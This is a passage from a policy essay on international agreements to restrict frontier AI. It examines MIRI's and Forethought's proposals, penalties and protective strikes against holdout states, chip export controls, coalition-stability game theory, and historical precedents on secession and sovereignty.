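Members of the coalition would accept limits and inspections similar to those in MIRI's draft. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider moved on to more dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use force.

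The proposal's two main safeguards are that the agreement would state in advance the penalty for crossing each line, and that all members would impose penalties together, which would spread any retaliation among them. The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population, so early signatories would not have to confront a superpower alone. Together, the European Union and India would just about meet both conditions.

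The drafters hope the coalition would grow as the disadvantages of staying outside increased. If one superpower joined, the other would face a much stronger bloc and might follow. That could work if the superpowers still saw AI as one valuable industry among several. It would be much harder once their leaders believed superintelligence was a few years away, because they might accept a few years of isolation in exchange for permanent dominance. The drafters acknowledge this, which is why they include the right to use force.

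In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that the plan could work at all. He praises its honesty about what success would take, which he describes as threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He does not believe any American government would let other countries decide its AI policy, since resisting foreign pressure would be an easy political win at home.

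The United States could also bargain with or threaten members one at a time, as it does in trade disputes. The drafters concede that their first version does not deal with this. They suggest heavy penalties for members that defect, but think the coalition would ultimately depend on governments that really fear superintelligence or a world run by one or two superpowers. Few governments have shown that much fear so far. The military threat is even less believable, because no middle power could bomb an American or Chinese data centre without risking a war it would lose.

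### MIRI's rules for non-parties

MIRI's draft would reward outsiders much less for good behaviour than Forethought's plan would. Under Article I, only parties may own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that stayed out and trained no AI would still lose access to large numbers of chips.

MIRI argues that even harmless outsiders cause trouble, because members have to pay to monitor them. A dishonest member could move forbidden research to their territory, and scientists could move there too. Companies based there could undercut companies that pay for inspections, and the undercut companies would then lobby their own governments to stay out. MIRI therefore wants to turn outsiders into members by offering them supervised computing power, technical help and, if they are poor, a lower share of the costs. Those that refused would be denied chips and face bans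 on their AI services.

The draft would also require members to make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere in the world. Scientists who moved to a holdout could risk arrest. This gets around the rule that a treaty binds only states that consent to it, because a state may generally regulate its own citizens abroad. The ban would not affect the holdout's own scientists.

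If all this failed, Article XII would allow any party to take "protective actions" against another party or an outsider. Scher and colleagues include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. The article sets several conditions:

- There must be credible evidence that the target is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the treaty's limits.
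- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council must come first.
- The attacker must limit harm to civilians and may not use the action to change a government or take territory or resources.
- It must publish its purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping, as soon as security allows.
- The Executive Council then reviews the action and can penalise a party that misused the article.

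These conditions are stricter than what governments usually accept when they go to war. Their weakness is that the attacker judges the evidence itself, and the review comes only after the attack. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. The United States and China, the Council's two members, could each block a finding against itself. The earlier version, Article XII in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at least required the Council to report its review to a conference of all the parties.

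The evidence requirement is also weaker than it looks, because *If Anyone Builds It* defines any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An outsider that trained a model of a size common in 2025 would qualify, even if the model was far from dangerous. The proportionality requirement should rule out an air strike in such a case, but the attacker would be the first to decide what was proportionate.

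Parties would promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression and not to retaliate. A holdout would have made no such promise and could invoke its right of self-defence. If the holdout were India or Pakistan, it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The promise might not hold even between parties, because the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties and forbids most uses of force.

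MIRI replies that governments which understood the danger might attack with or without a treaty, and that the agreement would at least let them try inspections, sanctions and dispute settlement first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang lend some support to the idea that governments would attack. They forecast that great powers would use cyberattacks or even bombs to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence alone, a claim Delaney examines in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Scher and colleagues add that an explicit rule deters better than an unstated one and lets the drafters set limits. This is a reasonable argument for regulating strikes. But advance permission could make a strike easier to justify at home, and the draft contains little to prevent that beyond the attacker's own restraint.

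Article I of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the reason for accepting these risks. It notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and compares a single superintelligence built by an outsider to a mass nuclear war. Readers who share that view will find Article XII restrained, but those who think superintelligence is far off, or that developers can probably control it, will see the article as permission to bomb computer centres.

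### Nozick's independents

The legal arguments leave open whether it is fair to force a rule on somebody who never agreed to it. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, considered this problem for individuals. He was an American philosopher who believed that people have strong rights against interference, and he wanted to show against anarchists that a state could arise without violating them. The argument goes like this:

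1. People without a government hire private agencies to protect them. In each region one agency becomes dominant, because customers prefer the one that wins most disputes.
2. A few people, the "independents", do not join. They catch and punish those who wrong them on their own.
3. An independent might use careless methods and punish an innocent person. The agency may therefore stop independents from using methods that it considers unreliable or unfair on its customers.
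4. Independents can then no longer defend themselves properly against those customers, so the agency owes them compensation. The cheapest way to pay it is to protect them in such disputes.
5. The agency now controls the use of force in its territory and protects everyone there, which makes it a minimal state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains why compensation matters so much to Nozick. He denied that a benefit to society could justify sacrificing one person for others, so the agency cannot justify its actions merely by pointing out that most people are safer.

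Nozick also had to explain why the agency should not let independents take risks and pay for any damage. Part of his answer is that people who know they may be hurt suffer from fear even if they expect compensation, and those who are frightened but never hurt get nothing. The case for prohibition is stronger for superintelligence, because the worst accidents would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

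The compensation depends on what the agency forbids. In Nozick's example, a man with epilepsy may not drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. Driving is a normal and important part of life, so the people who benefit from the ban should make up for the disadvantage, for instance by helping with his taxi fares. They do not have to compensate him for every pleasure he loses, and they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

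MIRI in effect treats frontier training as Russian roulette. If that is right, a holdout deserves no compensation for giving up training. But denying chips also restricts the use of existing AI, which is more like driving, and MIRI offers holdouts little for that loss unless they join. Forethought's plan fits Nozick's principle better. Its project would share profits and sell access to its models, and its promise to respect sovereignty resembles the protection the agency owes to independents. However, a project that trains frontier AI itself cannot call the activity Russian roulette when others do it, so it has to show that its own methods are safer.

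Murray Rothbard, the anarchist economist whose ideas had provoked Nozick's book, rejected the argument in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, available from Mises Daily. Several of his objections carry over to AI. Almost everything people do carries some risk to others, so a power to forbid risky acts has no obvious limit. Independents also have as much reason to fear the dominant agency as it has to fear them. And no one can calculate compensation for a person who objects to the state's existence. A government that values its independence above money might likewise find any share of the profits insufficient.

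Rothbard also pointed out that the agency has no reason to interfere with an independent whose methods are reliable. A holdout could use this argument if its laboratory were as careful as the monopoly's. The monopoly would have to reply that two careful laboratories might race each other and become careless. That may well be correct, but Nozick's argument covers only unreliable methods, not competition.

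The Mises Wire argues instead that if customers keep moving to the strongest agency, there is no reason for the movement to stop while many independents remain, and without independents Nozick's argument applies to no one. This objection is weaker for states. Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a few had strong reasons to stay out and did.

The comparison is weakest where it treats a state as a person, because rights in Nozick's theory belong to individuals. A holdout's inhabitants may have had no say in their government's refusal, and they might suffer most from an embargo. If the compensation is owed to them, dividing equity by population comes closer to what the theory requires than dividing it equally between governments, but neither method ensures that the money reaches them.

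## Whether the monopoly could tolerate a state outside it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea left to do so. An AI monopoly might not survive a single state of that kind. The case for this view has three premises:

1. One outside builder of superintelligence would defeat the monopoly's purpose.
2. An outsider could build superintelligence before the members could stop it.
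3. The members could not pay or threaten the outsider enough to make it hold back.

If all three premises are true, any state that can act outside the monopoly can wreck it, so the monopoly must forbid effective exit to every state. It could still allow formal exit, because a state that leaves the treaty but cannot train a frontier model does the monopoly no harm. But the premises are true of only some states and some monopolies.

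### How much coverage each purpose needs

MIRI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. MIRI argues that a single incautious project outside the agreement could "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states". An agreement with only partial coverage might even raise the danger, because the most careful developers would slow down while reckless ones carried on.

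Small annual risks add up over decades. If five outsiders each had a 2 per cent chance per year of building superintelligence undetected, the chance that at least one would succeed within twenty years would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent, but a ban that looks safe in any one year can still be likely to fail eventually. Members that cheat in secret add to the risk in the same way, so universal membership would not remove it.

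MIRI nevertheless thinks that its agreement could work without every country signing, as long as no outsider has the chips needed to build superintelligence. If the members control chipmaking, an outsider could not replace its existing chips as they wear out and become outdated. MIRI expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the shortage with better algorithms.

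Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would build superintelligence itself, and a state outside the project would not defeat that purpose as long as it stayed behind. The project needs a lead so that it can pause to deal with safety problems, and Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. With a seven-month lead, the project could pause for seven months in total before a follower caught up.

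The project would widen its lead by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, a tenfold advantage in computing power equals about two years of algorithmic progress. The advantage shrinks if outsiders also buy more chips.

An outsider that lags can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A lead that keeps an outsider from overtaking the project does not stop the outsider from misusing abilities that the project had half a year earlier. To prevent such misuse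 as well, a monopoly would need much wider coverage.

### Detection and response

Whether an outsider could build superintelligence before anyone stopped it depends on three lengths of time. The members can respond in time only if:

breakout time > detection time + response time

Detection time runs from the outsider's decision to build until other states learn of it, and response time runs from then until they have stopped the project. Diplomatic protest counts as a response only if the outsider gives up.

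An outsider that owns 100,000 H100s but has no data centre for them would need about four months to build one and, on the earlier estimate, 290 days for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly 410 days in total. If others notice the construction after two months and take another year to agree on a response and make it work, they will be two weeks too late. If they take six months instead of a year, they will have about 170 days to spare. But one more year of algorithmic progress would shorten the run to 97 days and the whole project to 217, so even the six-month response would come too late. An outsider with a stolen copy of the best model fails the test whatever the others do.

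Detection is harder outside the treaty than inside it. MIRI's draft allows inspections of members within 24 hours when a credible concern arises, but states outside the treaty don't have to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips by tracing supply chains, monitoring power consumption, gathering intelligence and encouraging whistleblowers.

Response may take longer than detection. The Security Council did not impose broad sanctions on North Korea until about fourteen years after inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium. One government acting alone can also be slow. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. A licensing rule aimed at that practice took effect four years later, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim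 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies got another 90 days to obtain a licence.

MIRI's draft includes one faster procedure, under which the treaty's technical body could lower the training limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would last 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. This would speed up rule changes for members, but not the process of stopping a state outside the treaty that ignored the limit.

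### How far behind the followers are

China is the most capable potential outsider to an American-led project. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

A state that trains no models of its own could still download open-weight ones. Epoch AI found that these had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

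A change to another index supports the same conclusion. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved most of its index to tests with private questions or answers, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. On the revised index, the leading closed model scored 58 and the leading open-weight model, whose weights had not yet been released, scored 46.

For the response test, the gap in time between the top American and Chinese models is more useful than the gap in their scores. When models improve quickly, a small difference in scores can still represent months of work. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a finding from Stanford University's annual AI Index that the two countries' top models were only 2.7 per cent apart in score.

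All of these gaps would change under a monopoly. Followers currently learn from American research and models, so a monopoly that kept both secret would probably leave them further behind. But if the leader stopped work, followers would start to catch up. A project with a seven-month lead could not rely on that lead to last through a year-long pause.

### Falling costs

The amount of hardware needed for a given capability also falls quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. At that rate, a state that cannot get data-centre chips can still run a model nearly as good as the best from a year earlier, if somebody trains and releases a small enough one.

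Epoch's estimates of training compute show a similar fall. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scored slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out five months earlier and took perhaps eleven times as much compute. It scored about the same as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with perhaps 86 times as much. Epoch calls its figures for the two American models speculative, and xAI may simply have used its chips wastefully.

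Training a model close to the frontier of mid-2025 no longer requires a data centre that is easy to see from space. At the speeds assumed in the breakout calculation, a thousand H100s could carry out a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about 170 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a cluster that small. However, a secret builder would also need chips for experiments, and under a research ban might lack the published methods that Moonshot could draw on.

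### What denying chips does

The American rule of November 2026 is a current test of how much chip denial can achieve. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits by renting computing power in third countries.

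The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would reach MIRI's training limit in about 39 days but would need more than a century for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The rule is therefore suited to keeping Chinese companies away from the largest runs, but a ban as strict as MIRI's would need a far lower threshold.

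Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.3, had planned to release a much larger model in November, but one source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

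The delay to Z.AI's model began before the rule and also has another cause. Chinese developers have relied on distillation, training a model on answers from a stronger one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the companies as constrained by both measures. Both matter because distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of chips it does not have. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that the growing use of distillation could weaken the chip restrictions.

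Shortages also encourage efficiency. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion.

The rule is only a few weeks old, and all of these forecasts come from companies or people close to them. If the forecasts are right, denying a capable follower both chips and distillation delays it by about half a year. A delay that short is useful for keeping a lead but does very little for a ban that must last for decades. Members of a monopoly could restrict access more effectively than the United States has alone, especially if China joined them and stopped developing its own chip industry for outsiders' use.

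Distillation creates a further problem for Forethought's offer of model access to outsiders. Customers could use the answers the project sells them to help train a competing model, so a more generous offer makes it harder to keep them behind.

### Why states leave large coalitions

The remaining premise is that members could not buy off or deter an outsider. Economists have a standard way to study this. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont and colleagues called a cartel stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett applied the same test to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He found that a treaty can keep many members mainly when cooperation achieves little more than the countries would achieve on their own.

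In an example with ten equal states, a state that holds back from frontier AI loses 1, and each state that holds back gives all ten, including itself, a safety benefit worth 0.3. No state would hold back alone, because it would lose 1 to gain 0.3. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.

| States holding back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
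| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | none left |

If all ten states have joined and one leaves, it saves 1 and loses only the 0.3 of safety that its own restraint gave it, so its payoff rises from 2.0 to 2.7. A member of any coalition of five or more gains the same 0.7 by leaving. But if one member of a coalition of four leaves, the other three would each lose 0.1 by continuing to hold back, so they stop too, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.2. The coalition therefore stays at four, because a fifth state would see its payoff fall from 1.2 to 0.5 if it joined. The ten states then get 8 in total, compared with 20 if all of them had joined and stayed.

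A penalty of at least 0.7 on every outsider would keep all ten states in, because none could then gain by leaving. A members-only benefit worth 0.7 would do the same. Cash payments among the members would not work in this example, because ten equal states cannot all receive more than they pay in. The benefit has to be something that cooperation creates and that members can withhold from outsiders, such as access to the joint project's models.

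Trade sanctions also hurt the states that impose them. If nine members hold back and punish a tenth that has left, each of the nine gains 0.3 when the tenth returns. A member that loses more than 0.3 by imposing the sanctions would rather let the tenth stay out, unless it fears that others will leave too. Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on the penalties beforehand, but each will still be tempted to make an exception when it has to impose them.

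With these payoffs, it looks feasible to buy off and deter outsiders. A penalty of 0.7 is smaller than what a state gives up by holding back, and the whole group gains far more than that from staying together. But in the example, each state's restraint is useful whatever the others do, as with cuts in pollution, and this may not be true of superintelligence.

### When one builder can undo everyone's restraint

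In a modified version of the example, each of the ten states gets 2 only while all ten hold back. If one state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state gets 12 and the other nine get −10 each. If it loses control, all ten get −10.

If all ten states are certain of disaster, they hold back without any penalty, because building would exchange a payoff of 2 for one of −10. A state that is certain of success gains 10 by building, so a penalty of 0.7 will not stop it, and the members would need one of at least 10.

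Most governments would be uncertain. Let *q* be the chance of disaster as the state's leaders see it. Building is then worth:

12 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 12 − 22*q*

This exceeds 2 whenever *q* is below about 45 per cent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. In this example, leaders who accepted that figure would still build unless the expected penalty was at least 7.8, about eleven times the penalty that held the ten states together before.

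The result changes again if leaders take the disaster more seriously. If they counted the death of everyone as −100 instead of −10, they would build only if they thought the chance of disaster was below about 9 per cent. A government that put the chance at 10 per cent would then hold back without outside pressure. Two governments could therefore agree on the odds and still choose differently, because one cares more about winning or less about the worst outcome.

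Beliefs about the other states matter as much. If a government expects another state to build successfully, holding back gives it a payoff of −10, so building is the better choice unless disaster is certain. MIRI recognises that members might abandon the agreement and join the race if they discover a secret project and doubt that they can stop it. A ban therefore needs governments to believe both that superintelligence is dangerous and that everyone else is holding back.

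Persuading outside states to hold back is harder for a monopoly that builds superintelligence than for a ban. The monopoly asks them to stand aside while it builds something that could leave them with a payoff of −10, and they will agree only if they trust its promises. A ban gives a frightened government a better reason to hold back, since nobody is supposed to build. However, a joint project can tolerate outsiders that lag behind it, while a ban cannot tolerate even one that succeeds.

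Penalties also have to work before the outsider succeeds, because a state that controlled superintelligence might be able to ignore them. Finke points out that a good reputation is most valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trade, which is uncertain.

Forethought considers two expectations American leaders might have about AI, and the same reasoning could apply to any government. If they expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, they have only limited gains to make by going alone, and shared costs or market access could be enough to make them cooperate. If they expect an intelligence explosion, other countries' threats become more believable, because those countries would fear a total loss of power, but the United States would also gain much more by ignoring the threats. Forethought thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first expectation,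 though an international project is more likely under the second.

### Which outsiders are tolerable

Since the case for forbidding exit needs all three premises, an outsider is tolerable if any one of them is false of it. The conditions are not equally dependable:

- *It cannot build in time.* Its breakout time is longer than the time others need to notice and stop it, with a wide margin for error. This is the most dependable condition, because it does not require trusting the outsider's intentions.
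- *The monopoly needs only a lead.* The outsider must then be further behind than the total time the project might want to pause, and its weaker models must not be able to do intolerable harm.
- *It prefers to hold back.* Its leaders fear disaster and believe that others are holding back too, or the members can offer or threaten more than the prize is worth to them. An election or a coup could end this overnight.

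Most countries meet the first condition today because they have few advanced chips and no way to make them. They could refuse to sign, or leave, without endangering either kind of monopoly. China would not meet it. A joint project could tolerate China's absence only by limiting itself to short pauses, given a lead that has averaged seven months. A ban without China would fail unless the Chinese government decided to hold back anyway. The United States would be even harder to tolerate outside an agreement, because it starts ahead and others have few ways to stop it, as its possible departure from Intelsat for AGI showed.

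The argument therefore supports denying effective exit only to the handful of states with large data centres or copies of the best models. But that group would grow as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed. If algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, a state with a hundredth of the necessary chips will have enough in about four years without buying more. A research ban would slow this improvement, and lower limits on chips could offset some of it. A monopoly that let harmless states leave would have to check every year or two whether they were still harmless, and would need some power over those that no longer were.

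## Whether forbidding exit is what makes a sovereign

An organisation that could keep states in against their will, by force if necessary, would look much like a government above governments. One argument holds that it would be exactly that, whatever its founders called it:

1. A sovereign's authority is final. Nobody subject to it can overrule it or opt out.
2. If members may leave whenever they like, authority over them rests on their continuing consent, so it is not final.
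3. A body that forbids its members to leave, and can enforce the ban, does not depend on their consent, so its authority is final.
4. An AI monopoly must forbid exit and enforce the ban in order to work. It is therefore a sovereign, at least over frontier AI.

The conclusion is a little too broad even if the premises hold, because a monopoly needs to deny only effective exit, and only to states that could build frontier AI. The bigger problem is the claim that an enforced ban on exit makes authority final. If free exit rules out final authority, restricting exit is necessary for sovereignty, but that doesn't make it sufficient. For example, a prison governor keeps people in by force but still answers to the courts.

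Whether free exit rules out final authority seems to depend on what those who leave take with them. Most countries let their citizens emigrate, and France is still sovereign even though it does. Emigrants leave the territory behind, and French law still governs everything in it. A province that secedes takes its territory with it. A state leaving an AI monopoly resembles the province if it keeps its chips, and the emigrant if it has to give them up.

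### Hobbes and Kant

The classic case against a right to leave is *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, chapter 18 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), published just after the English civil war. In his account, people create a state by agreeing with one another to accept a ruler's decisions as their own, so anyone who backs out breaks an agreement with everyone else. Subjects cannot claim that a broken promise releases them, because the ruler has promised them nothing. They may not return to "the confusion of a disunited multitude" without the ruler's permission. Those who refuse to join remain in the earlier state of war, in which anyone may destroy them without injustice.

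The ban on leaving is only one of about a dozen rights that Hobbes calls the marks of sovereignty. Others include commanding the army, raising money, judging disputes, making the rules of property and deciding which doctrines people may teach. He thought these rights were useless if separated, because courts cannot enforce their judgments without an army and an army cannot function without money. On this view, a body that could forbid exit but had none of the other powers would not be a sovereign. Hobbes later limits the ban as well, since subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them. By the same reasoning, members of an AI monopoly could claim a right to leave if it failed to stop an outsider from building superintelligence.

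Immanuel Kant wanted states to form a league against war that they could leave. In section 61 of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he describes a congress that its member states could dissolve at any time. He contrasts it with the American union, which rests on a political constitution and is "therefore indissoluble". Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, explains that a government able to force states to stay in the union would be more sovereign than they were, and Kant wanted them to remain sovereign. Some scholars think that Kant favoured a league with coercive powers in a 1784 essay. Katz disputes this, but both sides accept that the league of 1797 was voluntary.

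Kant therefore supports much of the argument, but in his example a common constitution comes first and makes the union indissoluble. He does not claim that states could create a common government merely by promising never to leave.

*International Right and Kant's World-Federation* quotes two critics of Kant's voluntary league. Dodson objects that no state can count on the others for protection if each may excuse itself whenever it likes. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that the rights of world citizens need institutions that bind governments. A voluntary league against frontier AI would face Dodson's problem as soon as a capable member changed its mind, and if the league were strong enough to hold that member, it would no longer be the kind Kant wanted.

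### The American and European unions

Kant was too confident about the American union. The US Constitution does not mention secession, and in 1860 and 1861 eleven states declared that they had left. The Union army defeated them in 1865. In 1869 a dispute about money reached the Supreme Court, which used the case to settle the legal question.

In 1851, Congress gave Texas 5,000 bonds worth $1,000 each. Late in the Civil War, the state's rebel government handed some of them to George White and John Chiles, who promised supplies in return. After the war, Texas sued to get the bonds back. The Supreme Court could hear the claim directly only if Texas was a state of the Union, so in *Texas v. White* (1869) it had to decide whether Texas had ever left.

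In Texas v. White (1869), Chief Justice Salmon Chase held that Texas had not left the Union by declaring secession. The earlier Articles of Confederation had called the union perpetual, and the Constitution set out to make it "more perfect". Chase thought a perpetual union that had become more perfect must be indissoluble. According to the summary in U.S. Reports, a state could leave only "through revolution or through consent of the States". So even this famous ban on exit is conditional, because a state may leave if the others agree.

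Three justices dissented. Robert Grier wrote that, in the history since 1861, he could not "discover the State of Texas as one of these United States". According to the summary in *Texas v. White*, the dissenters thought the majority too formalistic because Texas had in fact been out of the Union. Chase's reasoning was thin, but his doctrine became settled law because the Union had already won the war and Texans went on to vote in federal elections and use federal courts.

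Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the opposite case in June 2009, when it ruled on whether Germany could ratify the Treaty of Lisbon. The treaty gave members of the European Union an explicit right to withdraw for the first time. A member needs neither a reason nor the others' permission, and if it cannot agree on terms with the EU, its membership ends two years after it gives notice. The court held that this right underlined the members' sovereignty and showed that the EU had not become a state. Germany's membership depended on its continuing will to belong. Britain used the withdrawal clause to leave in January 2020.

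Finke makes the same connection for AI. A government will want a plausible way out because its view of the risks may change quickly, and it is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty.

The German judgment supports the premise that a union lacks final authority if its members are free to leave, but not the claim that banning exit would create such authority. The court also relied on other facts, especially that the EU has only the powers its members have given it and cannot extend them on its own. The EU's treaties had no exit clause until December 2009, and Germany was just as sovereign before then as afterward.

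### Sovereign states that allow secession

If forbidding exit were a necessary mark of sovereignty, no sovereign state would allow its parts to leave. Several do, at least on paper.

Article 72 of the Soviet constitution of 1977 gave each of the fifteen republics the right to secede freely, as earlier Soviet constitutions had. The Communist Party ran the republics from Moscow, so none could use it. In March 1990 Lithuania declared its independence. Three weeks later the Soviet parliament passed a law on how to secede:

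- Two-thirds of all eligible voters in the republic had to approve, not just two-thirds of those who voted.
- A transition of up to five years followed, and voters could demand a second referendum in its last year.
- The central legislature had to confirm that the process was complete before the republic could go.
- If the referendum failed, the republic had to wait ten years before holding another.

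Lithuania ignored the law, arguing that the Soviet Union had annexed it illegally in 1940. Moscow cut off Lithuania's oil for more than two months, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed over a dozen people in Vilnius. The Soviet leadership recognised Lithuania's independence that September, after a failed coup broke the central government's power.

The Soviet case shows that a sovereign does not need a legal ban on exit, but it leaves open whether a sovereign must be able to prevent exit in practice. Soviet authority over Lithuania lasted as long as Moscow could prevent exit, and the constitution's wording on secession made no difference until the end.

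Ethiopia's constitution of 1995 goes further than the Soviet one, because it also contains the procedure. Article 39 gives every "nation, nationality and people" in the country an unconditional right to secede. Two-thirds of the group's legislature must vote for it, the federal government must hold a referendum within three years, and a simple majority then decides. No group has completed this procedure, so nobody knows whether the government would honour the result. (Eritrea became independent in 1993, before the constitution existed.)

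Canada is a better test, because its courts and governments can be expected to follow the rules. In 1995 voters in Quebec rejected independence by about one percentage point. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court whether Quebec could have left on its own. In 1998 the court answered that Quebec could not, under either Canadian or international law. But it added that if a clear majority of Quebeckers voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate, with no guarantee that the talks would succeed.

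The constitution of St Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean federation of two islands, gives Nevis the right to secede if two-thirds of those voting agree. Nevis held a vote in August 1998, but only about 62 per cent supported secession, so it stayed in the federation.

Canada and St Kitts both allow their parts to leave, and both are undoubtedly sovereign, so a sovereign need not forbid exit. But in each country the shared constitution decides how large a majority the departing part needs, whom it must negotiate with and what happens next. Texas could likewise leave the United States with the other states' consent. All three unions control the terms of exit, which is a weaker condition than forbidding it.

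### Bans on exit that created no sovereign

Many treaties give their parties no clear right to leave, including the UN Charter and the human rights covenant that North Korea tried to quit, but neither makes the UN a sovereign. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court, gave the legal reason in 1923. Germany had refused to let a ship carrying munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles obliged it to keep the canal open. The court rejected the idea that a state gives up its sovereignty by making a binding promise, since making such promises is one of the things a sovereign state can do.

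Cuba cannot end the American lease at Guantánamo Bay on its own. The 1903 lease recognises Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty" over the land but gives the United States complete jurisdiction and control. In 2008 the US Supreme Court concluded that Cuba was sovereign there in law and the United States in practice. American authority at the base comes partly from the limit on Cuba's right to end the lease, and partly from the soldiers, police and courts that the United States supplies.

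Hungary's attempt to leave the Warsaw Pact is the most violent case. The Soviet Union and seven allies signed this military treaty in May 1955. It was to last twenty years and had no provision for leaving earlier. On 1 November 1956, during a revolution, Prime Minister Imre Nagy announced that Hungary was withdrawing and would become neutral. Three days later Soviet forces attacked Budapest and installed a new government. About 2,500 Hungarians died, and the new government executed Nagy in 1958.

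Hungary had therefore faced a ban on exit that Moscow was willing and able to enforce, yet in law it remained a state, with its own seat at the UN. Moscow could enforce the ban because it already dominated Hungary before the pact existed, through its troops there and its control of the ruling party. There is some truth in the objection that Hungary's legal status was a fiction and Moscow was its real sovereign, but the ban was not the source of Moscow's power.

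The Warsaw Pact itself was not the ruler either, because it was the Soviet Union that enforced the ban on leaving, for its own reasons and where it could. Albania stopped taking part in 1961 and formally left in 1968, and the Soviet Union did not force it to stay. Albania bordered no other member of the pact, so an invading army would have had to cross Yugoslavia or Greece or come by sea.

### A corrected test

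The argument conflates three things that are separate in the cases: a legal ban on leaving, the power to enforce it, and the members' acceptance that the body has final authority.

| Union or treaty | Law on leaving | Could anyone prevent it? | Did members accept its authority as final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States since 1865 | Only with the other states' consent | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet Union before 1990 | Free, on paper | Yes | Mostly, though often under pressure |
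| Canada | By negotiation | Untested | Yes |
| European Union since 2009 | Free, on notice | No | Only within the powers they gave it |
| Human rights covenant | No right to leave | No | No |
| Warsaw Pact | No right for twenty years | Yes for Hungary, no for Albania | No |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Canada were sovereign states, and the other three arrangements were not. The legal rules on leaving do not separate the two groups. The Soviet Union had one of the freest exit clauses in the table, while the two treaties with the strictest exit rules created no sovereign. Members' acceptance of the central authority separates the groups much better, but it was not enough by itself in 1861, when eleven American states stopped accepting the Union's authority and only an army could restore it.

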